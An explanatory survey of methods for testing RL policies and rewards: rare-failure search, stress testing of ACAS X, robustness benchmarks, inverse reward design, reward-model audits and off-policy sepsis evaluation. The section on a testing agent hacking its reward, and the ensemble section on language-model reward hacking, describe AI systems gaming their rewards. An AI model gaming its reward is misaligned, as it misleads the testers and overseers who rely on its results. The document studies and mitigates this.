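Showing that a car crashes less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A single crash during testing raises the requirement to about 474 million. These figures assume that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later and that the policy stays the same, so strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count.

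A test much shorter than hundreds of millions of miles will usually contain no crash, even if the car is too dangerous. Testers who can't drive that far have to focus on the situations where a failure is most likely.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for rare failures of policies in two simulators. In one, a car drove around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid started in a random pose and failed if it fell. The researchers could choose the track or the starting pose but not the chance events that followed.

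In the median case, the trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 runs of training. Another 300,000 runs would produce around three falls, which is too few to teach a model which poses are dangerous. Earlier versions of the policy fell much more often, however, and the training logs already contained their starting poses. The method uses these logs in four steps:

1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes from training, leaving out the earliest part, when the policy failed very often.
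2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure f(x) from the starting condition x. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random exploration at the time.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses) and pick the one with the highest f(x).
4. Run the final policy from there. If it passes, draw a new set and try again.

The predictor has to rank situations well by risk, but it doesn't have to estimate the final policy's failure rate accurately. If it overestimates every risk a hundredfold, step 3 still picks the same pose. A good ranking depends on the weaker versions of the policy failing in similar situations to the final one.

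The table gives the results. The search figures are medians over five policies, and the times for the guided search include training the predictor.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
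| Time to find a failure, guided search | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The gains are smaller in clock time, at 27 and 61 times, because training the predictor takes longer than the search itself. Needing fewer runs would matter more on a real robot, where each run is slow and someone has to supervise it.

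Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid policies never fell in this test because it had learned to cope with those starting poses, but it still fell from others.

### Estimating the failure rate without bias

Testers can't just count the failures in a guided test, because the test contains far more dangerous starts than normal use does. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If u(x) is the probability of start x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

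(1/n) × [w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ], with w(x) = u(x) / q(x)

where c is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that passes. A start that comes up 50 times too often in the test counts for a fiftieth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, even if the predictor is poor, as long as the test gives some probability to every start from which the policy could fail. (The same kind of weight is useful for judging a policy from recorded data, which a later section covers.)

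The predictor determines how many runs the estimate needs. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance is lowest when q(x), the probability of testing condition x, is proportional to u(x) × √f(x), where u(x) is the probability of meeting x in normal use and f(x) is the true probability of failure there. Suppose a robot meets a wet floor in 1% of its runs and falls in 1 in 100 of them, but falls in only one in a million runs on dry floors. Its overall failure rate is about 0.0001. The rule gives a weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to wet floors and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 to dry ones, so about half the test runs should use each.

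A fall on a wet floor then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. In 10,000 runs, 5,000 are on wet floors and about 50 of those end in a fall, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. Random testing would produce one fall in 10,000 runs on average, and none about 36% of the time.

A fall on a dry floor has a weight of 1.98, so one would triple the estimate. If the predictor misses some danger on dry floors, most tests of this size will not reveal it and will give a rate that is too low, while a few will give one that is far too high. These errors cancel on average, but a team that runs the test only once can't rely on that. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that a predictor trained on weaker policies usually overestimates risk, so dangerous starts are less likely to be neglected. They also suggest running random tests in parallel,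 which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

The estimates also help in choosing between policies. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so those 36 could not be ranked against each other. Guided testing led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not a safe default. This may be because the learner saw so few falls that the penalty for falling barely affected it.

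### The likeliest path to a collision

A dangerous start is only one way into an accident. A car can begin its trip on an empty road and meet a pedestrian ten minutes later. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searches over everything that happens along the way. A second learner controls the disturbances at each step, such as wind or the movements of other drivers, and tries to make the system fail. It receives

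- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s,
- a bonus R at the end if the system has failed,
- -d at the end if it hasn't, where d is how far the run was from a failure.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian steps out (probability 0.01) just as a sensor misses them (0.01), and also if an oncoming driver swerves across the road (0.000001). The log terms are -9.2 for the pedestrian and -13.8 for the swerve, so the search returns the pedestrian crash. A search that ignored probability could return only crashes where another driver is determined to hit the car, which almost no car can avoid. The bonus R has to be large, because with R = 0, an uneventful run that ended 5 metres from a crash would score about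 -5, higher than either crash.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see, so their learner chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances. Replaying the seeds reproduces any failure exactly. The search doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it can also test a neural network.

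The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft passed through each other's altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the advice was out of date by the time the pilot followed it. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system then told all three to climb or descend at the same rate. The developers already knew of that problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

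Other near-collisions occurred only when a pilot made a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre towards another aircraft. ACAS X could intervene earlier in such cases, but would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues leave that choice to the designers, who face much the same trade-off when they set a crash penalty in a reward function.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side on the same seeds and rewards the learner when one fails and the other doesn't. Among 27,000 paths, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. The reverse search found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. These counts are not accident rates, because the searches deliberately sought out failures, but they favor ACAS X, as do ordinary simulations, in which it lowered the risk by 17% to 54%. An engineer who changes a reward could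 use the same comparison to look for situations that the old policy handled and the new one doesn't.

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely path to failure. It doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, because many less likely paths may together be more probable than the one it finds. It also can't show that a system is safe. When a search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems.

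### From the simulator to the road

These searches all run in simulators, so the failures they find are only as realistic as the simulator. The ACAS X simulator had noiseless sensors, so the search couldn't find failures that noise would cause. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, and those alerts probably make sudden manoeuvres even rarer in reality than the simulation implied.

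Failures in a simulator often don't carry over to the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, combines many cheap simulated runs with a few expensive real ones to learn how far off the simulator is in each kind of scenario. Suppose the simulator predicts that a car will fail at 20% of steep junctions, but in real tests it fails at only 5% of them. The method would lower its predictions for similar junctions and run the next real tests elsewhere. It also favours scenarios that are realistic and different from those already tested. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. That is a much smaller gain than 3,100 times, but the two can't be compared directly because it is harder to find failures that also occur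 in the real system.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that existing autopilots that pass the hardest test cases don't always pass easier ones. For example, a car waiting to join a road might safely stay put when another car is three seconds away, but pull out and get hit when the other car is four seconds away. The second case is easier because there is more time, but the car makes a different decision. A search for failures therefore has to include moderately difficult situations as well as extreme ones. Changes in the vehicle's dynamics or sensors add further cases, which are covered in the next section.

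### When the testing agent hacks its reward

A learner that searches for failures has its own reward, which can also be wrong. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested the collision avoidance of a mobile factory robot in simulation. Their testing agent controlled a simulated worker and tried to make the robot hit him. At each step, the agent received a risk score of 100 to 200 for a collision, e^(-distance) when the robot was moving nearby, and 0 otherwise.

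The small scores were meant to guide the agent toward a collision, but it often collected them without trying to cause one. It walked the worker in front of the robot until a laser scanner triggered a safety stop, moved him away so that the robot started up again, and repeated this until time ran out. A collision ended the run, whereas repeated near approaches could keep adding to the score. If the simulator took 20 steps a second, an average of 0.25 per step over a 30-second run would total 150, as much as a typical collision. This is another case of careless reward shaping, and it is particularly awkward here because a team that saw few collisions might conclude that the robot was safe.

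Huck and colleagues addressed reward hacking by giving the agent only the highest risk score of the whole run, as a reward at the end. They found no reward hacking after the change, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%. The revised agent caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the original agent. Some of these collisions exposed a real design flaw, a gap between the areas the laser scanners covered.

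The revised agent caused more collisions, but not many more types of collision. The researchers defined nine types by features such as direction and speed. Across nine test settings, the agent found more types than random behaviour in four, the same number in four and fewer in one (five against seven). Once an agent has found one reliable way to cause a crash, it has little incentive to look for another. The study covers only one robot, but testers can easily guard against this problem by keeping some random tests or rewarding the agent for failures unlike those it has already found.

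### Tracing a failure back to the reward

After a search finds a failure, engineers have to work out whether the reward caused it. They should first check whether the system could have avoided the failure. In one of the three-aircraft encounters, an aircraft was caught between two others, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether it had any good way out. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that detects faults in both the agent and the environment.

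If the failure was avoidable, the engineers can compare the return of the failed run with that of a replay changed just enough to prevent the failure. This is the same loophole check used for hand-written rewards, except that nobody has to imagine the bad behaviour. For example, suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 for a delivery, loses 0.1 per second and loses 2 for bumping into someone. It meets a group of people blocking an aisle, pushes through, bumps one of them and delivers after 40 seconds, for a return of 10 - 4 - 2 = 4. Waiting for them to move would have taken another 30 seconds and returned 10 - 7 = 3. The reward is at fault because it favours the failed run.

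The opposite result is harder to interpret. Suppose the same robot takes a blind corner at full speed, bumps into a worker and again gets a return of 4. Slowing down would have taken 5 seconds longer but prevented the accident, for a return of 5.5. The reward may still be at fault, rather than the learning, because the robot can't see around the corner. If someone is there only once in 100 times, the delay lowers the return by 0.5 every time, while avoiding collisions raises it by an average of only 0.02, so full speed is the best policy under this reward. The penalty would have to exceed 50 before slowing down gave the higher average return. Comparing two single runs can't show this, so the engineers should replay the approach to the corner many times with different seeds and compare the average returns with and without slowing down.

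If the safer behaviour has the higher average return and the policy still doesn't choose it, the fault is more likely in the training than in the reward. The policy may have seen too few of the corners where it fails. Uesato and colleagues reduced their driving policy's failure rate roughly 20-fold by training it on tracks with sharper turns, without changing the reward.

### Waymo's record in 2026

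Driverless taxis can have a good average safety record and still handle a rare situation badly. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026, and reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. Waymo also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

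On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" and barred the cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, the second such halt of the year.

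Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that the cars hit nothing. Incidents like these therefore don't affect an injury-crash rate, however dangerous they were for the people working there. The comparison with human drivers may also be of little use for freeways, since the human benchmarks cover surface streets, according to an earlier version of Waymo's data page.

The record is a test of a whole driving system, including its sensors and software, and nobody outside the company can tell from it whether a reward played any part. It also shows that finding a rare failure is not enough, because similar incidents occurred on 18 May and the problem was therefore known almost six months before November.

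Testing a repair for a known failure takes far less driving than looking for unknown ones. Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 if they encountered about 3,000 closures without entering any, which would not require hundreds of millions of ordinary miles. A simulator could supply those closures quickly if it reproduced whatever caused the cars to enter them.

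## How are rewards and policies tested against conditions that differ from training?

Suppose a hospital robot can take a parcel down a wet corridor or go the long way round on a dry floor. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 50 if it falls, and the extra time on the dry route brings the return there down to 5. If the robot falls on 2% of its wet crossings, the wet corridor has an expected return of 0.98 × 10 - 0.02 × 50 = 8.8, so it looks like the better route. Three kinds of uncertainty affect this conclusion:

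- Chance. The designers know the rate is 2% but not whether the robot will fall on the next run. Enough runs in a simulator will give them a reliable average.
- Ignorance of the environment. The designers don't know the rate, because it depends on the floor, the wheels and the cleaning fluid. Extra runs in the same simulator don't help, because they all repeat the same mistaken rate.
- Ignorance of what people want. One day the liquid on the floor is a toxic drug, which the robot would spread through the ward on its wheels. The designers never pictured this, so the reward has no term for it, and even a perfect simulator would show a high return.

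The searches for rare failures in the previous section mostly address uncertainty from chance, since they don't change the simulator or the reward. The other two kinds of uncertainty need different tests.

### The robust objective

Suppose the fall rate could be either 2% or 12%. At 12%, the wet corridor returns 0.88 × 10 - 0.12 × 50 = 2.8. Its average over the two cases is 5.8, which is better than the dry route's 5, but its worst case is lower. Robust reinforcement learning, in its classical form, plans for the worst case:

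max over π, min over P in 𝒫: J(π; P)

Here P is a rule for how the environment responds to actions, 𝒫 is the set of rules the designers consider possible, and J is the expected return of policy π under P. A robot trained this way takes the dry route. Domain randomisation, the common alternative, draws friction, masses and similar quantities at random during training and maximises the average return, so a robot trained with it would take the wet corridor.

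The worst-case answer depends heavily on the set 𝒫. If the designers include a floor on which the robot always falls, it will never cross a wet patch, even a short one. If they leave out the 12% case, the wet corridor again scores best. Choosing the set is a safety decision, like choosing a crash penalty.

### Building a perturbation test

A perturbation test runs a trained policy under deliberately changed conditions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the changes by whether they affect the policy's observations, its actions, or the environment itself. The changes can be random, or an adversary can choose them to do as much damage as possible. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays and changes of scene. The table gives some of the papers' settings.

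| What changes | Setting |
|---|---|
| Gravity, body shape or motor strength | 0.6 to 1.4 times normal, in four levels of severity |
| Outside force | A push of 60 newtons every 250 steps |
| Sensor readings | Random noise equal to 10% of each reading's usual spread |
| Commands to the motors | A constant error of 0.05 on every motor |
| Timing | Readings that arrive 2 to 16 milliseconds late |
| Scene | A goal moved by 0.25 metres |

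Chen and colleagues tested 20 learning algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, under 220 single changes in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. They trained five copies of each policy, froze them and ran each one 20 times per condition. To compare tasks, they converted the average return R to

score = 100 × (R - R_min) / (R_max - R_min)

where R_min is typically the return of a random policy and R_max that of an expert. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe, and both groups got much worse as the changes grew.

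An algorithm's intended purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. For example, one that trains against false sensor readings also coped best with disturbed actions. In a further test of the strongest algorithms, a delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds reduced a hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its movement too late. Several changes at once hurt performance more than any one alone.

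The size of a change is also a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. For a robot policy that uses camera images, the strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm. Testers therefore can't make tests equally demanding just by making every change equally large.

### Averages, worst cases and pass marks

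Although the robust objective concerns the worst case, Chen and colleagues' main scores average over conditions, which can hide an almost complete failure in a single condition. Their breakdown by severity helps, but a safety team would also want the lowest score and the condition that produced it.

Pass marks also vary. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) varies the masses of a simulated robot and its cart from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and friction from 0 to 2, with 50 trials per parameter. A policy passes if it survives at least 30% of the trials and keeps roughly to the commanded speed. This threshold is reasonable for comparing training methods, but far too lenient for a robot that works near people. Even 50 trials without a fall would only establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%.

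Task performance can also hide a safety problem. Chen and colleagues had a simulated robot arm open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the ranges used in training. Two methods, SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation, succeeded about equally often, in 99.6% of runs. SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the safety limit in 84% of runs. Ordinary domain randomisation never did, which is unsurprising because its training included no such limit. A test that recorded only whether the drawer opened would not have shown this difference.

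### From changed simulators to real robots

A policy trained with domain randomisation can break a safety limit even when training included that limit. In the hospital example, suppose the designers allow falls on at most 8% of crossings. Training averages the fall rates of 2% and 12% on different floors to get 7%, so the wet corridor passes, but if the real floor's rate is 12%, the robot exceeds the limit.

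As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, found this on real hardware. With both a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, policies from domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation and broke it by a wide margin in reality. Their own method runs several simulators with different settings and adds a penalty wherever the predictions disagree:

adjusted cost = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a)

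Here c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predicted next states and λ sets the degree of caution. If three simulators all predict that the robot will roll 0.5 metres, v is 0. If they predict 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 metres, v is 0.04. Policies trained with this penalty stayed within the limit on both machines. On the car they also did better at the task, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target.

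As and colleagues prove that their policy is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Disagreement between the simulators is a reasonable guide to those errors when real conditions are close to the simulated ones. But if every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a loose wheel, they will agree and the penalty will be zero. The drawer test also offers some support for the method, though Laixi Shi co-wrote both papers.

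In a broader comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests whether simulators rank policies correctly, using five robot policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. These policies follow written instructions and learned mainly from demonstrations, not from a reward, but the same question applies to policies trained with a reward. The study varies the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled.

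| Simulator | Average rank correlation with real results | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | New objects |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | New layout |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | New layout (new objects not tested) |
| Real robot | – | New objects |

A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness. It ranked the policies perfectly under reworded instructions (a correlation of 1) but no better than chance under visual changes (a correlation of 0). But with only five policies, a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the differences between simulators are uncertain.

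Training the policies briefly in the REALM simulator before the test raised the simulator's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was a worse guide to which changes reduce performance most than it was with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to it.

Engineers can also change conditions on the real machine if a failure would do little harm. In *PushMimic* (2026), a humanoid robot pushed a 10 kg box on a treadmill that tilted from level to 12.6 degrees. The robot leaned forward by 0.71 degrees for each degree of slope, compared with 0.83 in simulation. These values are close, and they directly measure how the robot responded to the slope rather than how often it succeeded.

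### The written reward as evidence

All these tests keep the reward fixed, so they can't expose a harm that the reward leaves out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its written reward as evidence about the true one. The designer checked that the written reward led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it is informative about those environments and much less so about others.

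Suppose a designer gives a robot 10 for reaching a target, -1 for each square of dirt it crosses and -3 for each square of grass. On the training map, the direct route crosses three squares of grass and returns 10 - 9 = 1. A detour over five squares of dirt returns 5, so the robot takes the detour. How likely the designer was to write this reward depends on what she really wanted:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × G)

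where G is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. To keep the example small, let β be 1 and suppose she could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route.

If the true reward for grass is -3, the detour has a true return of 5 and the direct route 1, so the chance that the designer would write the reward leading to the detour is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 98%. If grass is no worse than dirt, the direct route has a true return of 7, and the chance falls to e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁷), or 12%. Starting from even odds, the robot should be 89% sure that she meant to penalise grass.

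The robot now moves to a new map that contains lava. The training map had no lava, so neither route crossed any, and the written reward is equally likely whatever value lava has. The robot has therefore learned nothing about lava, even though the written formula gives lava a value of 0. On the new map, a short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, while a longer route crosses six squares of dirt.

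| True value of lava | Return of the short route | Return of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| -20 | -12 | 4 |
| 0, as written | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 28 | 4 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. So does one that averages over the three possibilities, since the average for the short route is also 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the trajectory τ with the best worst case,

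max over τ, min over w: G_w(τ)

where w runs over a sample of plausible true rewards and G_w is the return under w. The worst case is -12 for the short route and 4 for the long one, so the robot goes round.

In simulation, on test maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way avoided lava that robots that took the reward literally walked into. They did so even without a lava detector, when their only input for each square was a list of 50 numbers. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the known terrains. The robot then had to infer what the designer wanted from behaviour planned on those labels, which have no simple relation to the 50 numbers.

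Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. If the starting position counts as zero under every plausible reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is sensible in a corridor but dangerous on a freeway. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one, and the 2017 version requires so much planning that it suits only small problems.

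A design team can apply the idea without the statistics by listing the weights that could change with no effect on behaviour in training, since the training runs provide no evidence that those weights are right.

### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models and comparing their scores is a simple way to find where plausible learned rewards disagree. In this invented example, three models score three answers to a medical question.

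| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with odd formatting | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, but long and confident | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

Model 1 alone would choose the oddly formatted answer. The ensemble avoids this mistake whether it uses the average or the lowest score. But all three models overrate the long, confident answer, so the ensemble does too, and their scores are too close together to reveal the error.

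In experiments for *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the random seed of the final training stage. Some kinds of hacking remained because every member made similar errors.

The arithmetic of averages explains the limit. If each of n models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

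σ² × (ρ + (1 - ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 reward models cuts the typical error to a tenth if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of models can cut it below 71% of its original size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√n, but warns that models fine-tuned from one base model may share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement reveals only the errors specific to individual members. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the members come from different data and base models.

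### Reward Auditor

Testers can also perturb the inputs of a single reward model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies ten kinds of change to prompts paired with two answers, one of which is known to be better. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five change the answers by substituting synonyms, increasing length, adding structured formatting, translating them, or both translating them and adding structured formatting.

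For each pair, the audit uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. The test then has three steps:

1. Subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it, and divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. This is the effect size. An average drop of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.12 gives 0.5.
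2. Flip the sign of each drop at random, many times over. If the change has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise, so the flipped data should look much like the real data.
3. Count how often the flipped data show an average drop at least as strong as the real one. If this happens c times in B attempts, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). None in 9,999 attempts gives 0.0001.

A model fails if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a user-chosen margin. Zang and colleagues also provide a correction for multiple testing, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm.

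An audit of 26 reward models found that, on general conversation, 22 showed a significant loss of confidence when the answers were translated, while the other four passed all ten tests. One of the 22 was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which scores highly on RewardBench 2. The models were steadier on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety, where the right answer depends more on judgement.

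The test shows that a kind of change systematically lowers a model's confidence on questions like those in the sample, but not that the model makes more mistakes. If its confidence in the better answer falls from 0.90 to 0.84 on every pair, it still chooses that answer every time. Some of the drop may be justified, since translating or lengthening an answer can make it worse.

Zang and colleagues tested whether the audit predicts training results, using five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They trained two policies against each, one on ordinary data and one on data with the same kinds of perturbation, and had GPT-5 judge which policy gave better answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the perturbed policy's win rate was -0.88, so the perturbations tended to harm policies more when the reward model had a higher risk score.

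This correlation is much stronger than most of those reported earlier between benchmark accuracy and reinforcement learning results, partly because of the choice of models. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one, with the order within each group left to chance, the correlation would still have averaged about -0.76. The result is good evidence that the audit separates robust reward models from fragile ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank models with similar scores. The win rate also compares each policy only with its unperturbed counterpart, so a reward model that is equally poor under all conditions would score well.

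### Conditions outside the tested range

A perturbation test covers only the range of conditions its designers chose. A robot that passes at 0.6 times normal motor strength may fall at 0.5, and one that passes every friction test may still fail because of glare from a window. None of the ten changes in Reward Auditor disguises a harmful request as fiction, so a reward model could pass them all and still reward harmful answers to such requests.

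Even within the range, there can be too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Ten conditions with five settings each can combine in nearly 10 million ways. Chen and colleagues tested 273 configurations in one of the largest studies of its kind.

Measurements from the real system help engineers choose the range of conditions to test. For the camera-based policy, Chen and colleagues took the delay (83 milliseconds) and motor error (0.02 radians) from the robot's logs and used them as the second of four test levels, so the two higher levels exceeded anything recorded. Engineers can also program a robot to stop or call a person when a measured quantity leaves the tested range. Both precautions work only for quantities that someone thought to measure.

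## How is a reward judged when the policy cannot be tried on patients?

Perturbation tests need a simulator or a machine that can fail without hurting anyone. In intensive care, no simulator reproduces a critically ill patient well enough to explore dangerous doses, and no hospital would let an untested policy choose treatments. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whose doctors chose their treatments to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

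The best-known case is sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids, and if blood pressure stays low they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about how much of each to give and when. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital.

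### What the AI Clinician learned

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The policy learned from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the data covered 17,083 patients and that each stay was cut into four-hour blocks, with each block assigned to one of 750 states. The policy has 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

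The reward came only at the end, and was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not. Returns ranged from -100 to +100. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because doctors and the policy may agree more often on patients who are easy to treat. The comparison also averaged the difference in dose over the whole stay. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little therefore counted as a perfect match.

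### Weighting the patients who match

The estimate of the policy's value came from importance weighting, which also corrects failure rates in searches for rare failures. The method finds patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and gives them extra weight to stand in for everyone else. For a patient treated over T steps, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

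where π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' policy, which researchers have to estimate from the records. With G for a patient's return, the new policy's estimated return is

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Suppose the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, and doctors pick that action half the time. Each matching step doubles a patient's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. About one in a million 20-step treatment courses matches at every step, and that patient gets a weight of 1,048,576. In a sample of 10,000 patients, there is a 99% chance that nobody matches and the estimate is 0. If one patient does match and has a return of 100, the estimate is 1,048,576 × 100 / 10,000 = 10,486, even though the highest possible return is 100. As with rare failures, these errors cancel only when averaged over many such samples.

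Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns and makes it less variable, but adds some bias. It still relies on patients whose treatment matched the policy's. The average stay in the study's data had 14.4 steps, so if clinicians had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only about one stay in 22,000 would match throughout. The MIMIC-III test set had 3,417 patients.

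The effective sample size shows how many patients an estimate really depends on:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report it for sepsis policies they tested on about 2,750 stays. Even after they blended each policy with a little of the doctors' behaviour to avoid zero weights, the effective sample size for their more stable training method was 26 to 50 patients with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps. The highest estimates, close to 100, came from the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes. One policy scored 96.9, above the doctors' 94.1, with an effective sample size of 2.2 patients.

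### Estimates from a model

A model-based estimate avoids these weights. Researchers use the records to learn how patients' states change after each treatment, then run the new policy in the resulting model. Komorowski and colleagues checked their model with 2.5 million simulated stays. It predicted 22.47% mortality, and actual mortality was 22.5%. However, the simulated patients received treatments drawn from the doctors' policy, so the close match doesn't show that the model is accurate for treatments that doctors seldom gave.

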